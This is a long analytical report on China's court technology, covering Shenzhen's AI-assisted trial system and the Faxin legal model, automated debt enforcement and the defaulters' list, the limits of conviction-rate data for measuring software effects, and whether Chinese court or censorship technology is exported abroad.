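By 31 August 2026 the system had assisted in more than 700,000 cases, up from the 600,000 reported in June. It had helped judges to read 609,000 files, conduct 269,000 hearings and write 678,000 documents. Shenzhen's courts closed 773,828 cases in 2025 alone, so the system has probably assisted in fewer than half of the cases they have closed since its launch. China Daily's earlier statement that the courts used the system in 95% of civil, commercial and administrative cases must rest on a looser definition of use, or on a much narrower range of cases.

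The Supreme People's Court has set up a base in Shenzhen to develop AI that courts across the country can share. It has also built the system's functions into "one network", its national platform. *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统*, a September 2026 post by the Guizhou television channel 百姓关注, reported that 23 intermediate and basic-level courts in 11 provinces were testing them. More courts will test the system before it gradually goes nationwide.

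Many Shenzhen judges resisted the system at first because it took effort to learn, but most accepted it after trying it. A senior judge who handles complicated company disputes told Liu that a person can overlook a detail even after writing down every fact, whereas AI does not forget. Judges who hear small loan claims had little use for the system because those claims need hardly any reasoning. Liu expects the system to be expensive. Courts in central and western China may gain less from the same computing costs because they often have lighter caseloads and fewer digital files. Liu still prefers an official system to having judges privately use commercial chatbots and risk leaking case data.

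The SPC also launched its own language model in November 2024, named after its Faxin legal database. Tsinghua University researchers developed it with ModelBest, a company with roots in the university, and the SPC's publishing house managed the project. According to Sprick, the training data come from China Judgments Online, the People's Court Case Database, the Faxin database and the internal advice website. The Shenzhen developers used most of the same sources, so the two models probably share some gaps.

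Marketing material advertises the Faxin model as having "a correct political orientation" and reliable legal content. It is unclear how the SPC tested the model, and Sprick found no LawBench results for it. He fears that judges in politically sensitive cases will be especially tempted to share responsibility with AI, and will then rely on a program whose designers built political preferences into it. He infers this from the model's design and describes no case in which it happened. The risk is more serious with a model that writes reasons than with one that only finds statutes, because written reasons can make a political choice look like a legal one.

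Sprick also cites an official report from 2023 that 98% of Chinese courts used generative AI. Because Shenzhen launched its system only in 2024, that figure probably includes older programs that fill in templates.

Judgments that these models help write may become training data for new models. Courts put almost 11 million judgments online in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023 but far fewer than the 19.2 million of 2020. Liu wants courts to publish all judgments so that the public can check their work. Researchers could then compare Shenzhen judgments from before and after June 2024 and see, for instance, whether judges still answer the losing side's best arguments as often as before.

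## Automated enforcement: seizing assets and restricting debtors

If the Shenzhen judge orders the former business partner to repay the 300,000 yuan and he doesn't pay, the woman can ask the court to enforce the judgment. Sentencing and drafting tools affect people only through a prosecutor or judge, but enforcement software acts on the debtor directly. It can freeze his bank account or stop him from buying a plane ticket.

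### Judgments that creditors could not collect

Many Chinese creditors used to win in court and get nothing. Losing parties had not complied with the judgment in 3.4 million cases in 2013 and 4.8 million in 2015, according to an SPC judge quoted in Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court & 43 other central institutions commit to punishing judgment debtors* (2016). The judge complained that debtors were still hiding or transferring property. Jiang Bixin, then a vice-president of the SPC, said that about 70% of debtors did not obey judgments willingly (SHINE's *Supreme court puts tough restrictions on defaulters*). Scholars have debated how bad the problem was.

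The courts now have five main measures. Under the SPC's rules, a person starts each of them and software does much of the rest:

| Measure | Who starts it | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Asset search | An authorised enforcement officer, after the creditor applies | Queries banks and registries |
| Freeze | The officer, or a judge before the trial | Locks the money at the bank |
| Auction | The enforcing court | Runs the bidding online |
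| Defaulters' list | The court, in a decision its president signs | Publishes the entry and sends it to other agencies |
| Travel and spending ban | The court, by order | Blocks ticket sales |

The computer systems at banks and railways don't check whether a debt is real or whether the debtor is poor, so someone at the court has to notice any problem.

### Finding and freezing the money

In 2013 the Supreme People's Court allowed courts to search and freeze bank deposits online. Only named officers may do so, and the court must register their credentials with the bank in advance. A year later, the Supreme People's Court and the banking regulator encouraged banks to answer searches automatically and in batches. The trade newspaper 中国贸易报 (2015) reported that courts would have links to more than 4,000 banks by the end of February 2016. An officer could then find, freeze and withdraw a debtor's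 money without leaving the office.

The search now extends well beyond bank accounts. It covers 16 types of information, including homes, cars, ships, securities and money held online, according to a proposal to the people's congress of Minhang, a district of Shanghai. The courts also work with more than ten government agencies, including the police ministry, the central bank and the civil aviation administration. Cao (2026) reports in *China courts step up enforcement, punish thousands for defying rulings* that the courts upgraded the search system in 2025 to detect hidden or transferred assets sooner.

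Suppose the search finds 300,000 yuan in one of the partner's accounts and 250,000 in another. If the officer sends both banks an order for the full debt, they will freeze 550,000 yuan in total, almost twice what he owes. SPC rules forbid courts from freezing clearly more than the debt, and the Civil Procedure Law requires them to leave debtors enough to live on. But neither bank can see the other's order, so the officer has to compare their replies and release the excess.

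The debtor usually learns of the freeze too late to prevent it, because the law lets an officer act as soon as the enforcement notice goes out. The rule is sensible, since a debtor with a week's warning could empty the account. The debtor can object in writing to the same court, which has 15 days to rule, and then ask the next higher court to reconsider.

Courts can also freeze assets before anyone has won the case. The Supreme People's Court (SPC) counted 5.837 million of these "preservation" cases in 2025 but did not include the total amount frozen in its annual report. The SPC praises such freezes for encouraging settlement. They protect claimants whose opponents are about to hide their money, but a company that cannot reach its cash may settle a weak claim against it just to pay its staff. In the loan case, the court could have frozen the partner's 300,000 yuan before the judge considered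 whether it was his share of the profits.

A claimant who has specific leads but can't identify the defendant's assets may ask for a search at this early stage. According to the Minhang proposal, most courts refuse all such requests, some grant all of them, and in others the decision depends on the judge. The proposal warns that these searches can invade the defendant's privacy. When the Supreme People's Court began testing online freezes of securities in 2016, it set a stricter standard for them. Courts may look only at the debtor's own holdings and use what they find only in that case.

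### Selling the debtor's property

If the partner has no cash but owns a flat, the court can sell it. Since January 2017, Supreme People's Court (SPC) rules have made online auctions the default for court sales, on websites that an SPC committee approves. The public can watch the whole process. Courts previously relied on commissioned auctions, which were slow, expensive and prone to corruption, as 李 (2016) reported from an SPC press conference.

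The debtor should receive notice at least three days before the court announces the sale. The court sets the starting price, which can be as low as 70% of the appraised value. If nobody bids, the court can cut the price by up to a fifth and try again. A flat appraised at 1 million yuan could therefore sell for 560,000, leaving the debtor without a home and possibly still in debt. The debtor can ask the court to cancel the sale on limited grounds, such as a system fault, hacking or a data error that distorted the result and seriously harmed him.

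Results were much better in 2015, when courts reported selling 84% of lots at an average premium of 36.7%. But they held more than 124,000 auctions to dispose of about 57,000 lots, so many lots probably went through more than one auction. At a Supreme People's Court meeting in July 2026, officials noted that the share of online auctions ending in a sale was falling and linked this to the state of the economy.

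### The list of defaulters

The SPC launched its public list of judgment defaulters (失信被执行人名单) in 2013. Failing to pay is not enough to get on it. Under the Supreme People's Court rules, the debtor must also have done at least one of the following:

- refused to pay despite being able to
- obstructed enforcement, for example with forged evidence or threats
- evaded enforcement through sham lawsuits or by hiding property
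- broken the rules on reporting assets
- violated a spending ban
- broken a settlement with the creditor without good reason

Only the first ground expressly requires the court to find that the debtor can pay. As the rules are written, a court could list someone with no money for failing to report their assets. The SPC now says that courts should not list people who truly have nothing to seize.

The enforcement notice must warn the debtor about the list. The court can list a debtor at the creditor's request or on its own initiative, and the court president must sign a written decision that gives reasons. Courts added 2.457 million entries in 2024, according to SPC data reposted by the trading platform Webull. China has roughly 3,500 courts, so each added about 700 entries on average, or nearly three every working day. A president signing that many decisions is unlikely to examine each one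 closely.

A debtor who disputes a listing applies to the court that made it, which has 15 days to answer. If it refuses, he has ten days to appeal to the next higher court, which has another 15 days to decide. His name stays online in the meantime, so a mistaken listing can last about six weeks even if everyone meets the deadlines. Once the court accepts that it made a mistake, it has three working days to remove the entry.

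Paying the debt does not always get a debtor off the list. If a debtor was listed only for refusing to pay, the court must remove them within three working days of payment. Listings on the other five grounds last two years, which courts can extend to as many as five in serious cases, and early removal is at the court's discretion, so these debtors have less incentive to pay. Suzhou's 2020 rules on credit repair partly restore that incentive for debtors listed for both kinds of reason, who should generally be removed altogether once they have paid. Students in Suzhou who got into debt through campus loans can also apply for relief.

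A court must also delete a listing that has no fixed term if it has closed the case for lack of assets, at least two searches have found nothing, and nobody has offered useful leads. Suzhou requires six months between searches. Under this rule, the search results come close to determining the answer to a legal question by themselves, in the debtor's favour.

Courts can also publish defaulters' names in newspapers, on television and on notice boards. In August 2026, several courts in Jiangxi published the details of 132 defaulters and asked readers whether they knew any of them (凤凰网's *集中曝光132人！江西多地法院发布失信被执行人名单* (2026)). Readers were supposed to urge those they knew to pay.

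### Flights, fast trains and private schools

A spending ban is separate from listing, but a court can impose both on the same debtor. According to China Justice Observer, the bans cover flights, every seat on G-numbered high-speed trains, star-rated hotels and property purchases. They also prevent debtors from paying high private-school fees, which affects debtors' children.

The bans depend on other institutions. The SPC first signed an agreement with six government departments and the national railway company, and 44 central institutions had committed to punishing defaulters by 2016. The early restrictions also covered soft-sleeper trains, loans, credit cards and senior company posts, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s high court orders blanket ban to deny debt defaulters jobs*.

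Debtors normally know about the lawsuit that led to the ban, but China Justice Observer warns that a court with the wrong contact details may give judgment against someone who never heard of the case. Such a person might first learn of the debt when they try to buy a ticket online and can't. Courts can lift a ban temporarily for reasons such as medical treatment. The SPC's 2026 report mentions a debtor who faced criminal punishment for lying about needing treatment and going abroad to gamble.

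The bans and account freezes also have gaps. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) describes a debtor in Jiangsu named Gu who bought air and high-speed rail tickets despite a ban and made 25 trips abroad. While his own account was frozen, he used his parents-in-law's bank cards to make more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. A court eventually convicted him.

### A list, not a score

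Courts impose these bans on people they have listed for particular conduct in a particular case. They do not use a single national score to decide who can fly, although people outside China often attribute the bans to a low "social credit score". Chen wrote in 2022 that the smart court could access police, prosecutor and government databases and integrate with "China's social credit system". That system is largely a collection of separate lists and records.

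*关于《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）》的说明* (2024), from the national planning agency (国家发展改革委), sets out 14 kinds of penalty and restriction. It requires every serious-default list to have a basis in law, regulations or central policy, and departments may not add lists on their own. The note builds on a State Council document available in English as DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions Concerning Further Perfecting Structures to Restrain Trust-Breaking* (2020).

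Since 1 October 2026, a new list from the financial regulator has covered people who obtain loans by fraud, among others. According to Xinhua, it has its own grounds for listing people, who can respond before they are listed and apply for early removal after a year.

People understandably confuse the list of defaulters with a score, because someone listed over one debt can lose access to flights, loans and public contracts. Courts send defaulters' names to banks, licensing offices, procurement authorities and credit-reporting agencies. A bank may well count a listing against a borrower in its own credit rating.

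### Whether debtors pay more

By the SPC's figures, courts recovered 2.2 trillion yuan in 2025, and the share of civil judgments that people obeyed without enforcement rose by 2.7 percentage points. The number of people listed fell by 5.2%, having first fallen in 2024. An SPC enforcement official told Cao this was a "positive signal", and China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* treated the 2024 fall as a decline in noncompliance itself.

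But the list can shrink without anyone paying more. Courts now spare debtors who have no assets and give a grace period to some who may be able to pay later. They also removed 2.821 million entries through "credit repair" in 2024, 35.4% more than the year before. These changes may be fairer to debtors, but they make the length of the list a poor measure of compliance.

Recovery rates have recently fallen. The figures for 2025 come from GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2025) and those for 2026 from the Supreme People's Court:

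| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First-time enforcement cases | 5.312 million | 5.838 million |
| Completion rate | 41.96% | 40.86% |
| Recovery rate | 54.38% | 51.14% |

The completion rate is roughly the share of cases in which the creditor gets everything due, and the recovery rate is the share of the money claimed that courts collect. A weaker economy could explain both declines, so they do not prove that the measures fail. Because courts gained access to bank data at different times, a difference-in-differences study comparing courts with and without access would be a better test, but the official figures don't include this comparison.

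The search system probably helps creditors most, because a debtor with money in an account can no longer keep it simply by refusing to pay. Travel bans and public shaming work less directly, by putting pressure on debtors who can pay and want to fly or protect their reputation. They don't help creditors collect from debtors who have no money.

### Mistakes and debtors with nothing

It is hard to tell how often courts freeze too much money or list the wrong person. With identity numbers, searches should rarely match a stranger with the same name, but the SPC's 2026 report gives no error rate. It reports 367 corrected problems, such as disproportionate penalties against companies, but not how many involved frozen assets.

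Misconduct by officials is easier to document. In 2019 the Supreme People's Court told higher courts to investigate passive, selective or "disorderly" enforcement by examining both the case and the officers responsible. A total of 1,004 court staff faced punishment in 2025 for abusing their power over trials or enforcement. A search system that records each query could help expose such abuse, but it also gives a corrupt officer quick access to a debtor's finances.

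Honest debtors who cannot pay have few legal options. China's national bankruptcy law mainly covers companies, though Shenzhen and Xiamen have their own rules for individuals. In Shenzhen's first personal liquidation case, the court cancelled the debtor's remaining debts after a four-year observation period. According to People's Daily, a draft revision of the national law would let courts suspend enforcement while they examine a bankruptcy petition and would improve the rules for individuals who are jointly liable for debts. If the business partner in Shenzhen has no money, he can apply for personal bankruptcy. In most of China, someone with the same debt would not have that option and would remain subject to the court's searches for assets.

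## Conviction rates: what software could change and what has been measured

The conviction rate is the share of defendants receiving a criminal judgment whom the court finds guilty. Chinese courts already convict nearly everyone they judge, so the rate has almost no room to rise, whereas the share of debts that courts recover can move by several percentage points in a year. A program that made judges more willing to convict would barely change the conviction rate. Most of its effects would appear earlier, when officials decide whom to arrest and charge, or later, in sentences and appeals.

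### How rarely courts acquit

Between 2014 and June 2019, courts sentenced 7.1 million defendants and acquitted 5,232 for lack of evidence, according to China Daily's *Thousands of defendants exonerated* (2019). This puts the conviction rate at about 99.93%, or slightly lower if courts acquitted others on different grounds. Dui Hua, an American group that follows criminal justice in China, also found that trials rarely end in acquittal, based on yearbook tables for 2017.

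Officials have released counts for several later periods. The figures marked "about" follow by arithmetic from percentage changes in the Supreme People's Court's reports.

| Period | Defendants acquitted | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to June 2019 | 5,232 | Insufficient evidence only |
| 2016–2020 | about 5,480 | No breakdown |
| 2021–2025 | 3,221 | No breakdown |
| 2022 | about 631 | About 354 in public and 277 in private prosecutions |
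| 2023 | 804 | 465 in public and 339 in private prosecutions |
| 2024 | 418 | Public prosecutions only, as counted by prosecutors |
| 2025 | 294 | No breakdown |

In a private prosecution, the victim brings the case instead of the procuratorate. Software that checks police files would usually have nothing to review in these cases, which produced 42% of the acquittals in 2023.

Chinese prosecutors charged 1.404 million people in 2025, and courts acquitted 294. If courts judged about as many people as prosecutors charged that year, the conviction rate was roughly 99.98%. Courts also let prosecutors withdraw charges against 1,235 people, over four times as many as they acquitted. If withdrawals count as failed prosecutions, the rate was about 99.89%.

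The SPC reads the 41.2% fall in acquittals between the two five-year periods as evidence that police, prosecutors and courts now check one another better. It adds that retrials cleared 116 wrongly convicted people in 2021, 122 in 2023 and 39 in 2025. Experts in Caixin's *Why So Few People Are Found Not Guilty in China* (2025) attribute the rarity of acquittals to courts' aversion to risk and to an evaluation system that ties prosecutors' performance to conviction rates. Both explanations may be partly right. According to the Supreme People's Procuratorate, prosecutors re-examine every public prosecution that ends in acquittal. This gives them a reason to withdraw a weak case before the judge rules.

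Yearly acquittal counts don't follow the spread of software in any simple way. Acquittals rose by 27% in 2023, then fell to less than half the 2023 level by 2025, while courts kept adding tools. The very high conviction rate also predates most of the tools, since the 2014–2019 figures begin three years before Shanghai first tried its 206 system.

### The ceiling

Suppose, as an illustration, that courts judge 1,000,000 defendants and acquit 500 of them:

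conviction rate = 999,500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 99.95%

largest possible rise = 100% − 99.95% = 0.05 percentage points

Even if software led judges to stop acquitting defendants, the conviction rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points, though the effect on the 500 people who would otherwise have been acquitted would be enormous.

A smaller effect would be very hard to detect. At this rate, courts in a city with 20,000 defendants a year would acquit an average of ten. If they acquitted seven after adopting a new program, researchers could not distinguish the fall from chance, because a count that averages ten often varies by three from year to year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-third fall in acquittals by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 235,000 defendants judged with the program and as many without it. They would need even more at the lower acquittal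 rate of 2025.

The conviction rate could fall much further than it could rise. If evidence checks had led judges to acquit even one defendant in a hundred, there would be an obvious drop in the national figures, and there is none. This is one of the few firm conclusions the official counts support.

A conviction rate can also rise while fewer innocent people are convicted. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 suspects, 100 are innocent. Without software, prosecutors charge them all, and judges acquit ten of the innocent and convict everyone else. With software that finds gaps in the evidence, prosecutors drop the cases against 80 of the innocent, and judges acquit two of the remaining 20 and convict everyone else. The conviction rate rises from 99.9% to 99.98%, while wrongful convictions fall from 90 to 18. The same rise could also occur if judges trusted case files because a program had approved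 them, so one can't identify the cause from the rate alone.

### Arrests, charges and cases that never reach a judge

In August 2009, robbers killed a mother and daughter in their shop. Police suspected a man named Zhao and asked prosecutors in Gansu province to approve his arrest. The prosecutors refused because they found contradictions in his confession and two bloodstains that came from neither him nor the victims. Fifteen years later, a DNA match led police to another man. Evidence-checking programs look for flaws like these, though no software was involved in this case. Zhao never stood trial for the killings, so conviction rates do not reflect the prosecutors' refusal.

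Self-defence cases show the same pattern on a larger scale. Courts acquitted 77 defendants on this ground between 2021 and 2023, according to the Supreme People's Court. In 2025 alone, prosecutors refused to arrest or charge 339 people because they had acted in self-defence.

Prosecutors' decisions vary much more than verdicts, as the Supreme People's Procuratorate's figures show:

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
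|---|---|---|---|
| People arrested | 1,088,000 | 494,000 | 664,000 |
| People charged | 1,819,000 | 1,439,000 | 1,404,000 |
| People not charged | 190,000 | 513,000 | 347,000 |
| Share not charged | 9.5% | 26.3% | 19.8% |

Swings this large could easily obscure an effect of software, but software is a poor explanation for them. Arrests fell by more than half in three years and then rose by a third, while the tools kept spreading. The pandemic and changes in prosecution policy are more likely causes.

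The arrest stage is a promising place to look for an effect. 单 reports in the procuratorate's newspaper that 44.1% of the people whose arrest prosecutors refused in 2025 were suspected of minor crimes and, in the prosecutors' view, did not need to be in custody. Danger scores such as Shanghai's are meant to inform this judgment about custody. If a score led officials to detain one more suspect in twenty, tens of thousands more people a year could be detained before trial without any change in the conviction rate. The national figures don't show how long suspects stay in detention, although courts reported clearing 2,455 long-delayed cases in 2023 in which 6,909 people were still in custody.

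Closer scrutiny of files can also hurt suspects. In 2025 prosecutors charged 29,000 people whom the police had not sent to them for prosecution. A program that spots an accomplice's name in a statement might add to that number. Prosecutors also run a national platform with 837 data models that search for errors and missed cases. It produced 350,200 leads, of which 169,000 became supervision cases. These figures don't measure how many suspects were better or worse off as a result.

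Police use some software before there is a suspect. Guo and Yang describe a system in Suzhou that uses 382 variables, including the weather and the time of sunset, to direct patrols. Crime reports at one police station fell by 54% in the system's first three months. There is no other station for comparison, so the season could explain part of the fall. But if such systems do prevent or uncover certain crimes, they change the mix of cases that reaches prosecutors and judges.

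### Plea leniency and other rival causes

Plea leniency is the strongest alternative to software as an explanation for recent trends. It became law just as many criminal-justice tools were spreading, and it also affects acquittals, sentences and appeals.

In 2025, defendants appealed in 3.1% of plea leniency cases and about 36.5% of others. If *p* is the share of plea leniency cases, then:

overall appeal rate = (*p* × 3.1%) + ((1 − *p*) × 36.5%)

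With *p* at 84.8%, the official share for 2025, the result is about 8.2%, compared with 11.5% if *p* were ten points lower. A court where guilty pleas become more common could therefore report a large drop in appeals even if its software had no effect on anyone, provided that the additional defendants who plead guilty appeal as rarely as others who plead guilty.

Yet plea leniency doesn't explain why convictions are almost certain. If 15.2% of the people charged in 2025 did not plead guilty under the procedure, they numbered about 213,000. Even if all 294 acquittals came from this group, courts convicted 99.86% of its members. The overall conviction rate was already about 99.93% in a period mostly before the 2018 law.

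The mix of crimes has changed too. After new rules on drunk driving, the number of people sentenced for it fell from 320,000 in 2023 to 231,000 in 2025. Prosecutions for helping online crime, such as by lending bank cards to fraudsters, fell by 61.7% in 2025. Shifts like these change the average sentence even when the sentence for each crime stays the same. Suppose a court sentences 30 drunk drivers to two months each and 70 other offenders to 20 months each. The average is 14.6 months. If the number of drunk drivers falls to 15 the next year and nothing else changes, the average rises to 16.8 months, and a researcher who looked only at averages might attribute the rise to a new sentencing program.

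Prosecutors' incentives have also changed. In October 2024, only four months after Shenzhen introduced its language model, the Supreme People's Procuratorate abolished its performance indicators and stopped ranking local offices by their data. This may have weakened the pressure that Caixin's experts describe, but software may bring some of it back locally. According to Guo and Yang, a system in Jiangsu province tracks how many cases each prosecutor handles and how well, and its results can influence promotions and rewards.

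### What causal studies have measured

Nobody seems to have published a study estimating the causal effect of Chinese court or prosecution software on convictions, although one may exist in the large Chinese-language literature. The closest causal research is about the speed and quality of court work.

Lou (2025), in *AI-assisted courts, trial efficiency, and judicial effectiveness*, studies two reforms using difference-in-differences, a method missing from Shenzhen's caseload figures. Courts first introduced software that transcribes hearings. Some then held trials without a clerk, because the software could keep the record. Lou combined judgments, livestreamed trials and internal records of when courts received the technology, and found that the reforms significantly improved efficiency and what the thesis calls judicial effectiveness. The gains did not come from making judges work more,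 and the likely reasons for them include easier record-keeping, fewer language problems in the courtroom and better use of staff time.

The abstract doesn't quantify these gains, so it is unclear whether the software saved minutes or days. The study also has little bearing on convictions, because a transcription program doesn't suggest a verdict or a sentence. It might still affect an outcome indirectly, for instance if a fuller record helped a defendant to appeal, but the effect would probably be small.

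*Algorithm as Manager*, a preliminary draft, estimates the effects of programs that assign cases to judges. It uses 66 million court documents to compare provinces that had adopted a new assignment system with those that had not yet adopted one. In the eight provinces that chose random assignment, performance fell by 0.054 on a standardised index, mainly because more parties appealed. An index of judges' effort fell by 0.114, as judgments became shorter and cited fewer legal provisions. The 18 provinces that chose machine learning showed no significant change in either index.

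The draft's explanation is that random assignment gave difficult cases to less experienced judges, while machine learning largely copied how managers had previously matched cases to judges. This is plausible, though shorter judgments may simply be clearer. The comparison also assumes that the timing of each province's adoption was unrelated to how its courts were already developing. The study at least shows that researchers can measure the effects of court software across most of China, and that an algorithm praised for its fairness can have a drawback. It doesn't measure whether criminal defendants fared better or worse.

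There is even less research on sentences. In *Does China Achieve the Goal of Treating Like Cases Alike?*, Mingyang Chen (2024) compared the wording of 523 judgments. Courts gave similar reasons in similar cases, but more similar cases did not receive significantly more similar sentences. The method is too limited to support Chen's conclusion that Chinese courts do not yet treat like cases alike, because two judgments can share most of their words and still differ in the sum stolen, and 523 judgments may be too few to reveal a weak connection. The study also does not compare courts with and without similar-case software. It could become a useful test of the software if it were repeated on judgments from before and after the software was introduced, comparing legal facts instead of word counts.

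### Missing judgments

Most outside researchers rely on the judgments that courts put online, and the number of these has changed dramatically. 第一财经 gives the totals up to 2025:

| Year | Judgments posted online |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 million |
| 2021 | 14.9 million |
| 2022 | 10.4 million |
| 2023 | 5.0 million |
| 2024 | 9.7 million |
| 2025 | 11.0 million |

Missing judgments can distort the acquittal rate because courts don't choose them at random, and outsiders can rarely tell why a particular judgment is absent. For example, suppose a province issues 100,000 criminal judgments a year, of which 50 are acquittals. If it posts all of them in the first year but only 80% of convictions and 40% of acquittals in the second, the website will show 79,960 convictions and 20 acquittals for the second year. The apparent acquittal rate will fall by half, from 0.05% to 0.025%, even though the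 courts decided exactly as before. If the province installed new software between the two years, the software would appear to have caused the drop.

The recovery in publication since 2023 creates a similar problem, because the SPC also widened the range of case types when it increased publication in early 2024. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of a change in publication only if the change affects courts with and without the software equally. *Algorithm as Manager* partly addresses this problem by repeating its analysis without the courts that published less.

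Even a complete set of judgments would leave out people who were never charged. To study decisions made before trial, outsiders would need the procuratorates' files. The courts' internal library, which opened in January 2024, has a fuller collection of judgments, but only court staff can search it.

### When controlling for more makes the answer worse

Researchers trying to compare similar cases may control for every variable in their data. Benjamin Chen (2025) warns in *Big Data Cannot Answer All Questions About Chinese Courts* that this can create a false connection between variables, a problem called collider bias. A collider is something that two separate causes can each produce. For example, a car may fail to start because its battery is dead or its tank is empty. Although the two faults are unrelated among cars in general, a car that won't start is much more likely to have a dead battery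 if its tank is full.

Chen's legal example is about whether rich litigants win more often because judges favour them. Comparing only litigants who have lawyers, to account for the rich being better able to afford them, could mislead. There is some evidence that Chinese litigants hire lawyers mainly when their case is doubtful, so a poor person with a lawyer probably has a weak case, while a rich person may have hired one simply because they could afford to. The rich would therefore win more often in this comparison even if judges were completely impartial.

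Guilty pleas can create the same problem in studies of sentencing software. Suppose that 100 suspects face strong evidence and 100 face weak evidence, and that prosecutors offer 12 months in strong cases and eight in weak ones. Without the software, 90 suspects with strong evidence against them plead guilty, along with 40 of the others. Then prosecutors start showing suspects a predicted sentence. This persuades 30 more people in the weak group to plead guilty. The average sentence among those who plead guilty changes as follows:

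before = ((90 × 12) + (40 × 8)) ÷ 130 = 10.8 months

after = ((90 × 12) + (70 × 8)) ÷ 160 = 10.3 months

The offers are the same as before, and 30 people have given up a defence that might have succeeded, yet the software appears to have shortened sentences by half a month. As this example shows, matching cases by plea would improve the comparison of acceptance rates in Shanghai only if the 206 system has no influence on who pleads guilty. If it does have an influence, researchers should match only on facts settled before anyone used the software, such as the offence and the suspect's criminal record.

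### A study that could settle the question

The Supreme People's Procuratorate is testing software that assists prosecutors throughout a criminal case. The procuratorate could extend the software in stages and draw lots to decide which offices receive it first. Every office would eventually get it, and the lottery would not delay it for any office that the state had otherwise decided to give it to immediately. Peru's experiment with assigning environmental cases shows that a public agency can run such a trial.

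The study should follow every suspect from the moment police ask for an arrest, including those whom prosecutors later release. It would record days in custody, the charge, any plea, the recommended and final sentences, withdrawals, appeals and retrials. Researchers would then compare all suspects in offices that had the software with all suspects in offices that did not, including cases in which the prosecutor never opened the program. Excluding those cases would bring back the selection problem that the lottery was meant to remove.

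Such a study would need about 6,500 suspects in each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 22% in the share of suspects whom prosecutors decline to charge, if the lottery assigned suspects individually. It would need more if the lottery assigned whole offices, because prosecutors in the same office tend to decide alike. Even so, a few provinces could probably supply enough cases within a year. Measuring the effect on convictions would take far longer.

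The hardest part would be finding out whether the decisions were right. A panel of experienced judges and defence lawyers could read a random sample of files without knowing which offices had the software. The sample should include dropped cases as well as convictions. Without the dropped cases, the researchers might learn that prosecutors with the software released more people, but not whether they had released the innocent ones.

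## Digital-infrastructure deals: do they carry court software abroad?

The Digital Silk Road is one possible route for Chinese court software to reach other countries. It is a loose label for many deals, with no fixed list of projects, and covers networks, data centres, surveillance systems and related services. Typically, a government wants a mobile network or a national data centre, and a Chinese company builds it, often with a loan from a Chinese state bank. The same company may then maintain it for years.

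A digital-infrastructure deal does not automatically include court software. A Chinese-built network carries data for any program, and a court can keep its files in a Chinese-built data centre while using software from a local firm. The judiciary or the justice ministry would normally have to choose and pay for something like Shanghai's 206 system separately. Still, the infrastructure deal could make that purchase more likely, because the supplier already has engineers in the country, officials already have contacts at the supplier, and the lender may agree to finance the software as well.

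### The prediction that courts come next

In Brookings' *How the U.S. can compete with China on digital justice technology* (2021), Jason Tashea, an American specialist in justice technology, argues that China's court technology could follow its surveillance tools abroad. Tashea writes that those tools had already reached at least 18 countries, including Ecuador, Ethiopia and Malaysia. Courts are a plausible next market because some 5.1 billion people lack access to a justice system, many governments want cheaper and faster courts, and no country has done more than China to digitise its own. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent built much of China's court technology.

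American courts were little competition. Tashea cites a 2015 study in which 26 state court systems could not provide data on the number of cases filed and disposed of in a year. A government looking for a complete digital court might therefore find that a Chinese company had the most to offer.

China also has a political reason to promote its courts abroad. *How the SPC Supports the Development of Foreign-Related Rule of Law* (2024) explains that the Party leadership expects Chinese legal institutions, including the courts, to take a more prominent role internationally. The full export claim is that China has a product, a motive, a sales channel and customers with a real need.

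Tashea presents China's surveillance exports as fact but only predicts the export of its digitised justice system, which "may be its next offering". Tashea names no foreign court that had bought or installed it. Tashea also asks Congress for $500 million for American court technology, which is a reason to present the competition as urgent. The prediction may still be right, and after five years there has been time for some of the expected sales to happen.

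### Five grades of evidence

Claims about Chinese exports often mix very different kinds of evidence. It helps to rank this evidence by how directly it connects a Chinese supplier to a foreign court's work.

| Grade | Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A signed contract for court software | A government or court agreed to buy it | Whether the software ever worked |
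| 2 | A working deployment | Court staff use the program | How much it affects decisions |
| 3 | Hardware or cloud that courts happen to use | A Chinese company supplies the equipment | Who wrote the court software |
| 4 | Training and visits | Officials have seen a Chinese system | Whether they bought or copied anything |
| 5 | Resemblance alone | Two courts have similar tools | Whether there is any connection |

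A contract is the strongest evidence because it names the seller, the buyer and the product. Ideally, researchers would also have evidence from a deployment, which may reveal more about how the software affects judges. But journalists can easily misidentify the supplier of a deployed system, especially when a local firm has put its own name on the screen.

Hardware probably causes the most confusion. If a court's files are stored on Chinese servers, the supplier may be able to read them or cut off access. That is a serious security question, but it is separate from whether the court uses software to determine sentences.

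Resemblance to a Chinese smart court is weak evidence that a system came from China, because courts everywhere have too many cases and too much paper. Tashea mentions chatbots that help Estonians find court resources, an online civil tribunal in British Columbia and searchable court records under development in southwest Nigeria. Each resembles part of a Chinese smart court, but Tashea attributes none of them to China.

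### What strong evidence looks like

Censorship technology is one documented export. In 2024, about 100,000 internal documents linked to Geedge Networks, a Beijing company, leaked. Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's Great Firewall, founded the company in 2018. Reporters and researchers from groups including InterSecLab, Amnesty International and the Tor Project spent almost a year studying the files. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* summarises what they found.

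The files identify four foreign governments as clients:

- Kazakhstan, the first, from about 2019
- Ethiopia, from about 2021, after war broke out in Tigray
- Pakistan, from 2023, after the Canadian company Sandvine had left
- Myanmar, also from 2023, two years after the military coup

Geedge's system can filter websites, locate individual users, detect tools for getting around censorship and shut down the internet in a region. In Myanmar it helped the junta block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp. Geedge put time limits on its software licences, so clients had to keep paying.

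The evidence is strong because the files connect a named company to named governments, describe what the product does and place its equipment in particular networks. Some of the findings are disputed. Frontiir, an internet provider in Myanmar, denied helping with censorship and surveillance, although the files indicate that it had installed Geedge's hardware in its data centres. Still, internal documents are usually better evidence than a sales brochure because they aren't written to impress the public.

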